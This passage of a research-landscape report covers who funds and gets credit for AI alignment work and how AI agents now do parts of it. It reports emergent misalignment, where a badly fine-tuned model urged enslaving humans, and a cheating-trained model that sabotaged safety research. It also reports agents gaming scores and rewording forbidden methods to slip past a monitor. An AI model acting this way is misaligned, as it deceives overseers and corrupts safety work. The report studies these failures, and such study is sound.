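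There is also a practical case for payment. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need "a viable business model". Charities may support a few respected nonprofits, but it is less clear that they would pay indefinitely to test every new model from some of the world's richest companies.

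The other view is that what researchers may publish, and who chooses the question, matter more than who pays. Anthropic's arrangements with its evaluators show how much publication rights can vary within one company. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels:

| Level | Access | Right to publish | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
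| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

At the second and third levels, evaluators can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. SecureBio has less freedom, although it has published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and may get broader rights later. A professor who has a lab grant but can publish freely would be more independent in one important respect than a first-level evaluator who took no money from the lab.

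METR had worked under a similar compromise before. For its first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and examine private evidence about whether their AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the company. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control over the Frontier Risk Report, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

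A company that can approve or withhold the evidence an evaluator publishes still has considerable power. Readers who see the conclusion but not the facts behind it have to trust the evaluator's judgement, and the details a company regards as trade secrets can bear on the risk. Reuters reports that disputes over such details have led to redactions, and that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. The companies also choose their reviewers, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be agreeable even if the companies don't pay it.

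For evaluations of a particular company, the evidence better supports the second view. METR takes no money from the labs, yet it still had to negotiate with them over access and redactions. Money probably matters more for which topics researchers choose, but its influence there is harder to see because it would show up mainly as projects that nobody proposed. Charities have this kind of influence too, especially one as prominent as Coefficient Giving.

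Counting lab-funded work as inside work would also raise the labs' measured share. METR spent about $266,000 in 2024 for each of the 31 people it has on the 2025 list. At that rate, $10 million from the AI Safety Fund would pay for about 38 researcher-years, or 13 researchers for three years. Counting those 13 as inside researchers would raise the labs' share of researchers from 15% to 17%, even if we ignore the philanthropists' part of the fund. If labs paid for a quarter of all outside work, through fellowships and other grants, the same change would raise their share to 36%.

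## Papers written across the boundary, and who gets the credit

Labs also take part in outside research when their staff write papers with people at universities and nonprofits. Every rule for dividing the credit requires choosing who counts as an insider. The labs' share of the credit for three papers from 2026 is either zero or two-thirds, depending on whether people on a lab's fellowship count as lab staff.

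### The network of co-authors

*What holds AI safety together?*, a forum post by social science PhD students at Columbia University, maps co-authorship on 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The papers have 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced more of the papers than any other institution, but they rank well below elite universities in centrality to the co-authorship network.

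The students ranked institutions by eigenvector centrality. An institution scores highly if it writes papers with others that score highly, so a link to a well-connected university raises its score more than a link to an isolated start-up. A link also gets stronger as more authors on each side share a paper. If *a* authors come from one institution and *b* from the other, the strength is ln(1 + *ab*). A ten-author paper counts for 3.3 if the authors are split five and five, and 2.3 if they are split nine and one.

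A paper written entirely inside a lab adds to the lab's total without linking the lab to anyone outside it. The students call the labs "surprisingly insular", which fairly describes the network. But a lab with hundreds of researchers can staff a paper by itself more easily than a professor with four students can, so low centrality is poor evidence that a lab avoids outsiders.

For individual researchers, the students used betweenness centrality, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest chain of co-authors between two other people in the network. It is high for someone who connects groups that otherwise have no contact. Authors with several affiliations across the papers make up less than 10% of all authors but over 60% of those above the 75th percentile of betweenness. Most of them moved in mid-career, as Geoffrey Irving did when he left DeepMind for the UK AI Security Institute.

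These percentages are less striking than they look. Suppose two papers have ten authors each, and one person worked on both. That person lies on all 81 chains between one paper's nine other authors and the second paper's nine. Everyone else scores zero because they have only one paper, and its authors are all directly linked to each other. Only people with at least two papers can score above zero, and they also have the most chances to list a second affiliation.

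The published figures suggest that most authors scored zero. A quarter of 1,815 authors is about 454, and 60% of those would be 272 people. But 10% of all authors is only 182. Both percentages can be right only if about 300 authors or fewer are above the 75th percentile, which would happen if most authors tied at zero. In their larger network of safety and ethics papers, Roytburg and Miller left out the 78% of authors who had only one paper. Leaving out single-paper authors here too would show whether people with several affiliations stand out among those who could connect groups.

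It is still plausible that a few people connect the field's separate groups. Roytburg and Miller found that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics researchers, though these groups differ by subject rather than sector.

### A hand-picked canon

The students chose their papers by hand to represent what practitioners see as the canon. They started from landmark papers, followed forums and social media, and checked the result against four reading lists, including one from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and a Harvard syllabus. Their sample of 200 papers is less than a tenth the size of the three-conference count, which covers 2,328. Any bias could run in either direction, because university reading lists may favour university work, while forums and social media may favour the labs and nonprofits whose staff post there.

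A research fellow may list the university where they are doing a PhD, even if a lab employee supervised the project and the university had little to do with it. One commenter pointed out that the MATS fellowship alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and guessed that fellowship programmes' own lists would yield 400 to 500. These programmes borrow mentors from other institutions, which the commenter thought might explain why universities look so central. The students agreed that this was possible.

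### Three papers from 2026

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Hot Mess of AI* whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They split errors into bias, where a model gives the same wrong answer every time, and variance, where its answers change from one attempt to the next. The longer a model reasoned, the more of its error came from variance. Two of the five authors work at Anthropic and one at the nonprofit Constellation. The other two were on the Anthropic Fellows programme and also list EPFL, in Switzerland, and the University of Edinburgh as affiliations.

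In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of activity inside three language models that indicates how closely a model keeps to its usual role as an assistant. Keeping that activity within its normal range reduced harmful responses. Three of the five authors work at Anthropic, and one lists only MATS. The first author, Christina Lu, lists MATS, the Anthropic Fellows programme and Oxford.

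The third paper is *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It studies the safety and ethics literature and is not alignment research in the strict sense, but it is a good test of how to treat double affiliations because both authors list Carnegie Mellon and Kasirzadeh also lists Google DeepMind.

The table counts Anthropic's fellows as outsiders and credits them to the university they list, because a lab can pay for someone's research without employing them. It splits Kasirzadeh's half of the paper equally between Carnegie Mellon and DeepMind. Whole counting here gives each sector involved one full paper, and lead attribution goes by the first author.

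| Paper | Rule | Labs | Universities | Nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hägele and colleagues | Whole | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Fractional | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| | Lead | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lu and colleagues | Whole | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Fractional | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| | Lead | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* | Whole | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| | Fractional | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| | Lead | 0 | 1 | 0 |
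| All three | Whole | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| | Fractional | 1.25 | 1.35 | 0.4 |
| | Lead | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Labs took part in all three papers but led none. The gap is smaller for DeepMind at the main conferences, where it appeared 107 times but led only 42 papers. The result changes a great deal if Anthropic's fellows count as lab staff, which might well happen if a program classifies authors by searching their affiliations for the word "Anthropic".

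| Rule | Labs' share, fellows as outsiders | Labs' share, fellows as lab staff |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | 38% | 50% |
| Fractional | 42% | 62% |
| Lead | 0% | 67% |

Which organisation led a paper also depends on which author is treated as the lead. Hao and colleagues' study of foundation model papers credited the senior author, who is usually named last. Under that rule, *The Hot Mess of AI* and *The Assistant Axis* would both go to Anthropic, even if the fellows were counted as outsiders. The conference count can credit a fellowship programme, so it might assign *The Assistant Axis* to MATS. Universities, labs and nonprofits could therefore each claim to have led that paper.

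Strauss and colleagues assign each author one affiliation, but this rule doesn't settle whether Kasirzadeh counts under Carnegie Mellon or DeepMind, because both are among their eleven institutions. DeepMind's share of that paper could be zero or a half.

How fellows are counted also affects the network study. Going by its printed affiliations, *The Hot Mess of AI* links Anthropic to EPFL, Edinburgh and Constellation, with a combined strength of 3.3. If the fellows were counted as Anthropic staff, only the link to Constellation would remain, at 1.6. Correcting for fellowships would lower the universities' centrality, as the commenter suspected, but it would also make Anthropic look more insular.

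The effect on the field as a whole is limited. MATS leads 48 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers with full text in the conference count. Even if all 48 were credited to OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind, the three labs' share of led papers would rise only from 1.8–5.5% to 3.9–7.6%. Fellowships probably matter more in the preprints and blog posts that the count leaves out.

### Who produced emergent misalignment?

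Some research crosses the boundary without a joint paper. In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that training a language model on a small amount of bad data could make it broadly malicious, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Evans leads research at the nonprofit Truthful AI (Filan 2025). The group had trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. When a researcher asked such a model for three philosophical thoughts, it replied that AIs should enslave humans and rule the world, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025).

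*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes the discovery as an accident. Betley and colleagues tested the behaviour extensively but offered little explanation for it beyond a vague reference to a "malicious persona".

OpenAI published a fuller explanation in June. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) showed that the effect extended beyond code. Training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance also produced it, as did rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers. The effect appeared in models without safety training as well.

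They then looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. Using part of the model's original training data, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after the harmful training, picked 1,000 of those that had become more active, and tried strengthening each one. Ten of these strongly controlled the misbehaviour, and the most powerful was a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the badly trained versions.

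Hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have run that experiment, because it required GPT-4o's internal activity, its training data and versions of OpenAI's models without safety training. But researchers elsewhere reached a similar explanation using models whose weights anyone can download. Edward Turner and colleagues built smaller models that showed the effect more cleanly. Anna Soligo and colleagues found that separately trained models converged on nearly the same internal direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups this result with OpenAI's as evidence for the persona explanation. Wang and colleagues cite Soligo's work.

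Outsiders have also kept testing the effect. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts between 27% and 35% of the time. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that differences in response length explained most of a misaligned model's apparent recovery, which came almost at once after a few good examples. Wang and colleagues had reported a similar recovery with 200 harmless examples. The later experiments do not directly test that result, but they are a reason to recheck it.

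Anthropic extended the work in another direction. Evans told 80,000 Hours that the company had trained a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then became more broadly misaligned. When Anthropic's researchers had the model do safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the research.

The outside group deserves the credit for finding the effect, and OpenAI for the most detailed evidence about GPT-4o. Several groups share credit for the persona explanation. Betley and colleagues made the discovery by training an OpenAI model on insecure code that they had adapted from a 2024 paper led by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. Their work would have been harder without OpenAI and Anthropic, but that doesn't make either company a co-discoverer.

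Counting papers captures little of this. OpenAI's paper has nine authors, who all list OpenAI as their affiliation, so it counts entirely as a lab paper under every rule, even though the question came from outside. The author list also grew by two in the version published at ICLR (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026).

Public accounts have misplaced the credit in both directions. OpenAI's announcement, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), starts from "existing research", and its paper names Betley and colleagues as the discoverers. But an AI-generated summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *OpenAI Uncovers and Controls Harmful 'Personas' in AI Models* (2025), attributes the discovery to OpenAI. Qureshi, introducing the podcast with Evans, credits Evans's team with finding a "dial" inside models that controls how evil they are, which better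 describes what OpenAI and Soligo's group found.

### What the author list leaves out

A lab affiliation on a paper does not show whether the lab provided special access. The emergent misalignment paper from OpenAI depended on such access, but the two papers with Anthropic fellows studied models that outsiders could also use. Lu and colleagues worked with open models from Google, Alibaba and Meta, and none from Anthropic. Anthropic mainly contributed people and other resources to that paper.

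Limited access can also restrict which questions outsiders are able to answer. In subliminal learning, for instance, one model picks up another's traits from apparently unrelated text, such as lists of numbers. Researchers found the effect by training OpenAI's models through the company's paid online service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains a model, so *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) investigates the cause in open models instead. Its conclusions may or may not hold for the models in which the effect was most reliable.

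*Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) accounts for hidden resources by assuming that a team with even one company author can use that company's resources. It therefore classifies 44 of 100 sampled papers from a 2022 language-processing conference as industry papers. All three of the 2026 papers above would also count as industry papers under this rule. The rule is a reasonable way to find possible company influence, but it would exaggerate the labs' share of the work.

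Acknowledgements are an incomplete record of who paid for research. In *Open Science, Closed Models*, Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) examined 104,226 scientific papers that cite large AI models and found that 44% had no funding section or acknowledgement. Papers with a company co-author were more likely to adapt or build on a model, even after allowing for the funding they acknowledged. Trišović and Sivaloganathan think company resources may reach science through co-authors, though they can't prove it. A company has little reason to acknowledge the use of its own processors for an employee's project.

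Mentoring may lead to authorship on one paper and only an acknowledgement on another. Ethan Perez of Anthropic and Henry Sleight of Constellation are authors of *The Hot Mess of AI*. In *The Assistant Axis* they appear only in the acknowledgements, which also thank people for mentorship and for managing computing resources. If both had been authors of that paper too, with the other affiliations unchanged, Anthropic's fractional credit would have fallen slightly, from three authors in five to four in seven, even though the author list would have recorded more of Anthropic's help.

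Fractional counting also ignores how much time each author spent. *The Assistant Axis* has three Anthropic authors and two others. If the three spent one month each on it and the other two spent six months each, the lab would have supplied 20% of the time but would get 60% of the credit. These months are invented, and the real imbalance could just as easily run the other way.

The origin of a research question is the hardest thing to trace. *The Hot Mess of AI* tests an idea that its last author, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein of Anthropic, proposed in a 2023 blog post, and it includes his earlier survey results. Under the first-author rule, Anthropic gets no credit for this. But crediting him with the whole paper would be unfair to the fellows, because testing an idea on several models involves much more than proposing it in a blog post.

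### Would contribution statements help?

Many journals ask authors to state what each of them did. The publisher PLOS has done so since 2003, according to *Are research contributions assigned differently under the two contributorship classification systems* (2023). In 2016 PLOS replaced its own five categories with CRediT, a standard list of 14 roles that grew out of a 2012 workshop. Solen, Willett and McNutt (2026), in *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research*, cite an estimate that 22.5% of the 2024 publications in a large full-text database used CRediT.

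The list covers more of the missing information than one might expect:

| What the author list hides | Nearest CRediT role | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | Resources | Who granted it, and on what conditions |
| Computing power | Resources, funding acquisition | How much, and who paid |
| Mentoring | Supervision, including by people outside the core team | Mentors who are not authors |
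| Staff time | None | Hours or months worked |
| Choice of question | Conceptualization | Whether a funder or employer had narrowed the options |

Contribution statements are practical even for a large machine learning team. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) includes a grid with a row for each of its 11 authors and a column for each of CRediT's 14 roles. But a mark under "resources" doesn't show whether the person arranged time on a university's computers or computing credits from a company. CRediT describes people's roles, so it lacks the information about institutions needed to count the labs' share.

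Even with contribution statements, people could still argue about counting rules, because someone would also have to decide how much each role is worth. Suppose a statement for *The Hot Mess of AI* credited Sohl-Dickstein with the idea and the fellows with the experiments. If the idea counted for a third of the paper, the lab would get at least a third of the credit. If all 14 roles counted equally, the lab would get a fourteenth for the idea, plus credit for its staff's work in other roles.

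Authors may not report roles frankly. Solen and colleagues surveyed 21 researchers, who raised concerns about power differences within teams and the tedium of filling in another form. The sample is small and began with one author's recent collaborators, so it shows what kinds of problems exist but not how common they are. The concern about power seems especially relevant to fellows, because someone who hopes for a job at a lab has a reason to be generous about a mentor's contribution.

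Solen and colleagues recommend that conferences allow contribution statements without requiring them. That makes sense for giving individuals fair credit, but voluntary statements would be a poor basis for measuring the labs' share, because the papers that included them might not be typical. For that purpose, a few facts would be more useful than 14 roles: who paid each author during the project, who supplied the computing power and any private model access, and who proposed the question. Collecting them afterwards is slow. For *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), researchers went through the CVs and webpages of 681 authors from one conference because so few papers disclosed funding or employment.

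AI systems also contribute to papers, but author affiliations don't record this. Lu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, to help create the 275 characters in their experiment and to write the prompts for them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a "machine contribution statement" that would name the system, its version and what it did, while people remained responsible for the paper. Such statements would at least show how often outside researchers rely on a lab's model for part of their work.

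## Alignment research done by AI agents

In 2026, AI systems began to carry out whole pieces of alignment research, from reading the literature to training a model and testing the result. These agents have done well on problems where a program can score each attempt, but they failed an outside test that asked for a publishable answer to an open question.

Several of the projects come from Anthropic. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), published in March, describes an agent that retrains a language model to correct faults such as sycophancy and political bias, with little human help. In April, Anthropic announced a more ambitious project in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a small-scale stand-in for people supervising systems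 more capable than themselves. Wen and colleagues report that the agents outperformed human researchers, and take this as a sign that automating this kind of research is already practical.

### Ten failures, about 150 attempts at each

A broader study followed in August, in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 correct ten alignment failures, one at a time, in small open-weight models. They first published the paper as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, then retitled it *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which is narrower and describes the results better.

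| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model trained |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Deception | States something it "knows" to be false when under pressure | Gemma-2-2B |
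| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B |

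For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five research agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing a forum and a leaderboard. In each round, an agent chose a method, wrote a short paper explaining it and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, checked the code before training and rejected methods that copied answers from a stronger model or used the benchmarks' own data. A separate program then scored the trained model.

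The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it measured how much of the distance to a perfect result the training had closed:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.40 to 0.70 has closed half the gap to 1.00. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions across benchmarks, which is lower when results are uneven. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 43%, although the ordinary average is 63%. If a method makes no improvement on one of the benchmarks, its overall score is zero.

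Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The fixes still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Anthropic also says that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, but this claim is too strong. Scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues explain that their check would usually miss a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points, so it could rule out a collapse in capability but not a substantial loss.

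### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. These researchers had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop a method, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

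Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960 in model fees, less than the $1,200 paid to one researcher for eight hours, though the agents also used far more processor time to test their methods.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not see a score and try again, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure. The winning score is also the highest of many noisy measurements, so it probably overstates how good the method is. The researchers think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

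The agents' larger number of attempts could explain much of their success. The researchers submitted about four ideas per failure. If every attempt had the same chance of being the best, the agents would win on any one failure 97% of the time, and on all seven about 82% of the time. This model is crude because the agents' later attempts built on earlier ones, but it suggests that winning all seven is weak evidence that a typical agent idea is better than a typical human one.

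The scoring rule also favoured anyone who could see the results and improve their method. A person whose method helped on three benchmarks but not the fourth scored zero and could not revise it. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

The headline comparison for deception is especially misleading. Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the 20% is the average of six people's proposals, while the 85% is an average of the best results from several runs. Anthropic also says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would mean that proposal closed between 62% and 71% of the gap. The main idea of both methods was to train the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as without it.

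The agents relied heavily on published work. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods were variations on one known technique. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%, though they tried this only once.

They also started 30 runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests that the agents did not need a person to pick a starting point. It does not show that they could do without human ideas, because both groups could read the same literature.

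### Cheating, and a test on a commercial model

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. In others, the agent built training data that imitated the benchmark, or worded its description of a forbidden method to get it past the monitor. None of the methods they report as the best came from a cheating attempt. The detector was another copy of Opus 4.8, and Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating.

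One part of the study could only have been done at Anthropic. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten failures in an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the agent had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training.

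The winning method needed only about 2,400 training examples, but the agent had optimised for the same kind of test that produced the 65% figure. That test was Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another. The early version had also already received some alignment-related training. Chen and colleagues say the finding does not directly apply to alignment as a whole, since they measured only ten failures.

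### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 a much less defined task. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS and had an agent write its own paper on that question. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

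One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was close to alignment and concerned the personas a language model can adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when data in a table differ from what a model was built to handle. This is a robustness problem, which counts as safety research only under a broad definition.

The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 out of 6 for the first and 1 out of 6 for the second. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faults on rented processors, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Their first hypotheses were similar to the original authors'.

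The agents abandoned the most promising hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent. AI reviewers regularly criticized their work and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed to redesign their studies.

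The personas paper did have one potentially interesting result for research on emergent misalignment. Training a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make it broadly misaligned.

The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They repeated the robustness question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same problems, though that agent used its whole budget in just over two days. They plan to test newer models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5, so the result is best read as describing the agents of mid-2026.

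### Which alignment tasks suit agents

Both studies used Opus 4.8, so the difference in results probably has more to do with the tasks than with the model.

| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reduce a named failure in a given model | Answer a research question and write a paper |
| Attempts | About 150 per failure | One paper per question |
| Feedback | A score after each attempt | Written criticism from AI reviewers |
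| Final judge | Benchmarks and automated audits | Authors of the original papers |
| Outcome | Improvement on all ten failures | Two rejections |

An agent that gets a reliable score every hour or so can try many ideas and keep the best, so it does not need much judgement about which are good. An open question requires deciding what would count as an answer and whether a failed experiment refutes the idea or was just a bad experiment, and the agents made these decisions badly. The set-ups also differed, and five agents sharing a leaderboard may do better than one agent writing one paper.

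Agents can therefore already do useful work on known failures that have good tests, at least in small models. This work is closest to alignment training, which accounts for 457 of the 2,328 safety papers (20%) counted at the three main machine learning conferences. Agents can also do much of the engineering in other subfields. There is much less evidence that they can find a failure nobody has described, or build a convincing test for it. In Chen and colleagues' study, people chose the benchmarks and checked about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand for each one.

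Some of the most important alignment problems are hard to score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to align the next. The agents might sabotage the work, or they might fail to find a solution, in which case people would at least know that the agents had failed. Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned that the research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. People would then deploy a misaligned system, believing it to be safe.

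A proxy can sometimes let a program score a problem that it otherwise couldn't. Wen and colleagues did this for the problem of supervising stronger models, using a case in which they could measure how well the strong model had learned. But the experiment can't show whether a method that works there would also work when nobody has the right answers. The main disagreement about automated alignment research is how far to trust such proxies, and having agents run more experiments on the same proxies will not settle it.

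### The labs' own measures

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published figures on how much of their research AI now does. The figures are self-reported and cover all of their AI research, most of which is not about alignment.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. It did not work fully autonomously in any area measured. Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, which outsiders can't check. The company has urged other developers to publish the same measures, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says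 its model Claude is helping to build the next version*.

Anthropic also reported that in one week in July, safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the portion used for research carried out by AI. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* notes that these figures are conservative, because Anthropic classed work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work. If that week was typical, safety makes up a larger share of Anthropic's automated research than of its research as a whole, though most of the automated research is still on capabilities.

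About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. If 12% of them worked on safety, that would be 3,600 agents. This is only a guess, because the 12% is a share of computing power and some agents use far more of it than others. The two rejected papers also show that an agent is not equivalent to a researcher.

OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". Such a system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge the results. OpenAI says the system could also do alignment research, but its claim to have reached the goal is about AI research in general.

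Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation records 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work. In June, the agents' total was still below the human total. The median researcher who uses coding agents uses more than $600 worth of model time a day at public prices. Agents rarely do high-level planning, which fits the outside test, where they planned poorly.

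### Agents outside the labs

The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI leave out researchers elsewhere, many of whom can use the same companies' models. The personas test is one documented case of outsiders running an agent on a question close to alignment. It was far smaller than Anthropic's work, with only five runs, including pilots, and Kirgis and colleagues aimed to test the agents, not to produce alignment research. They also mention an AI Village experiment in which agents worked on open-ended post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a product. The agents chose their data poorly in that experiment too.

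The Anthropic projects are partly outside work under some counting rules. Of the three people who wrote the August study, one was on the Anthropic Fellows programme, one lists UC Berkeley as an affiliation and one works at Anthropic. Fractional counting credits Anthropic with a third of the paper, or two-thirds if the fellow counts as staff. The agents tried 1,601 methods, each with its own short write-up, but a count of publications includes only the one paper.

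Outsiders could repeat most of the August study. Anthropic has released the code, and anyone can download the small models. At $4 an hour, running the research agents on all ten failures would cost at most about $9,600 in model fees, plus processors and monitoring. A university group or small nonprofit could plausibly afford that.

Researchers outside the developers may find it harder to get access to the best agents. Kirgis and colleagues could not run their test on Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. They are trying to get access for future experiments. If Anthropic's own staff can use the model without those limits, they have better automated researchers than outside groups do, even when both work on the same question with the same budget.

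## If output comes to depend on computing power

The labs employ about 15% of the alignment researchers on the 2025 list. That figure will matter less if AI agents, which can already do some alignment work, start producing much of the research. A group's output would then also depend on how many agents it could run, and the labs have far more computing power than universities and nonprofits. How much the labs' share of the research would rise depends on how much more research the extra computing power produces, and on whether people can check the results.

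### A simple projection

The projection below is an illustration, not a forecast. It compares the output of the two sides:

lab output / outside output = (lab researchers / outside researchers)^(1 − *w*) × (lab compute / outside compute)^*w*

The first bracket compares numbers of people. The second compares inference compute, which here means the computing power each side spends on running AI models for alignment research. The weight *w*, from 0 to 1, is how much agents' work counts in output. Output depends only on people when *w* is 0 and only on compute when it is 1. Ten times as much compute multiplies a side's output by 1.6 if *w* is 0.2, by 3.2 if it is 0.5 and by 6.3 if it is 0.8. Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function and often use it for labour and capital.

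The first version of the 2025 list gives 90 researchers at labs and 530 elsewhere. Replacing 530 with the corrected 514 would change each result by less than a percentage point. If the labs hold 95% of the compute, a ratio of 19 to 1, and *w* is 0.5, both ratios are raised to the power 0.5, which means taking their square roots. The factor for researchers is √(90/530) = 0.41, and the factor for compute is √19 = 4.36. Multiplying them gives the labs 1.8 times everyone else's output, or 64% of the total.

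| Labs' share of compute | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.2 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.8 | Labs reach half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 19% | 29% | 41% | *w* = 1 |
| 80% | 15% | 24% | 45% | 68% | *w* ≈ 0.56 |
| 95% | 15% | 30% | 64% | 88% | *w* ≈ 0.38 |

The headcounts are rough, but they matter less as *w* rises. The labs plausibly employ between 10% and 35% of safety researchers. If they have 95% of the compute and *w* is 0.5, they would produce between 59% and 76% of the output.

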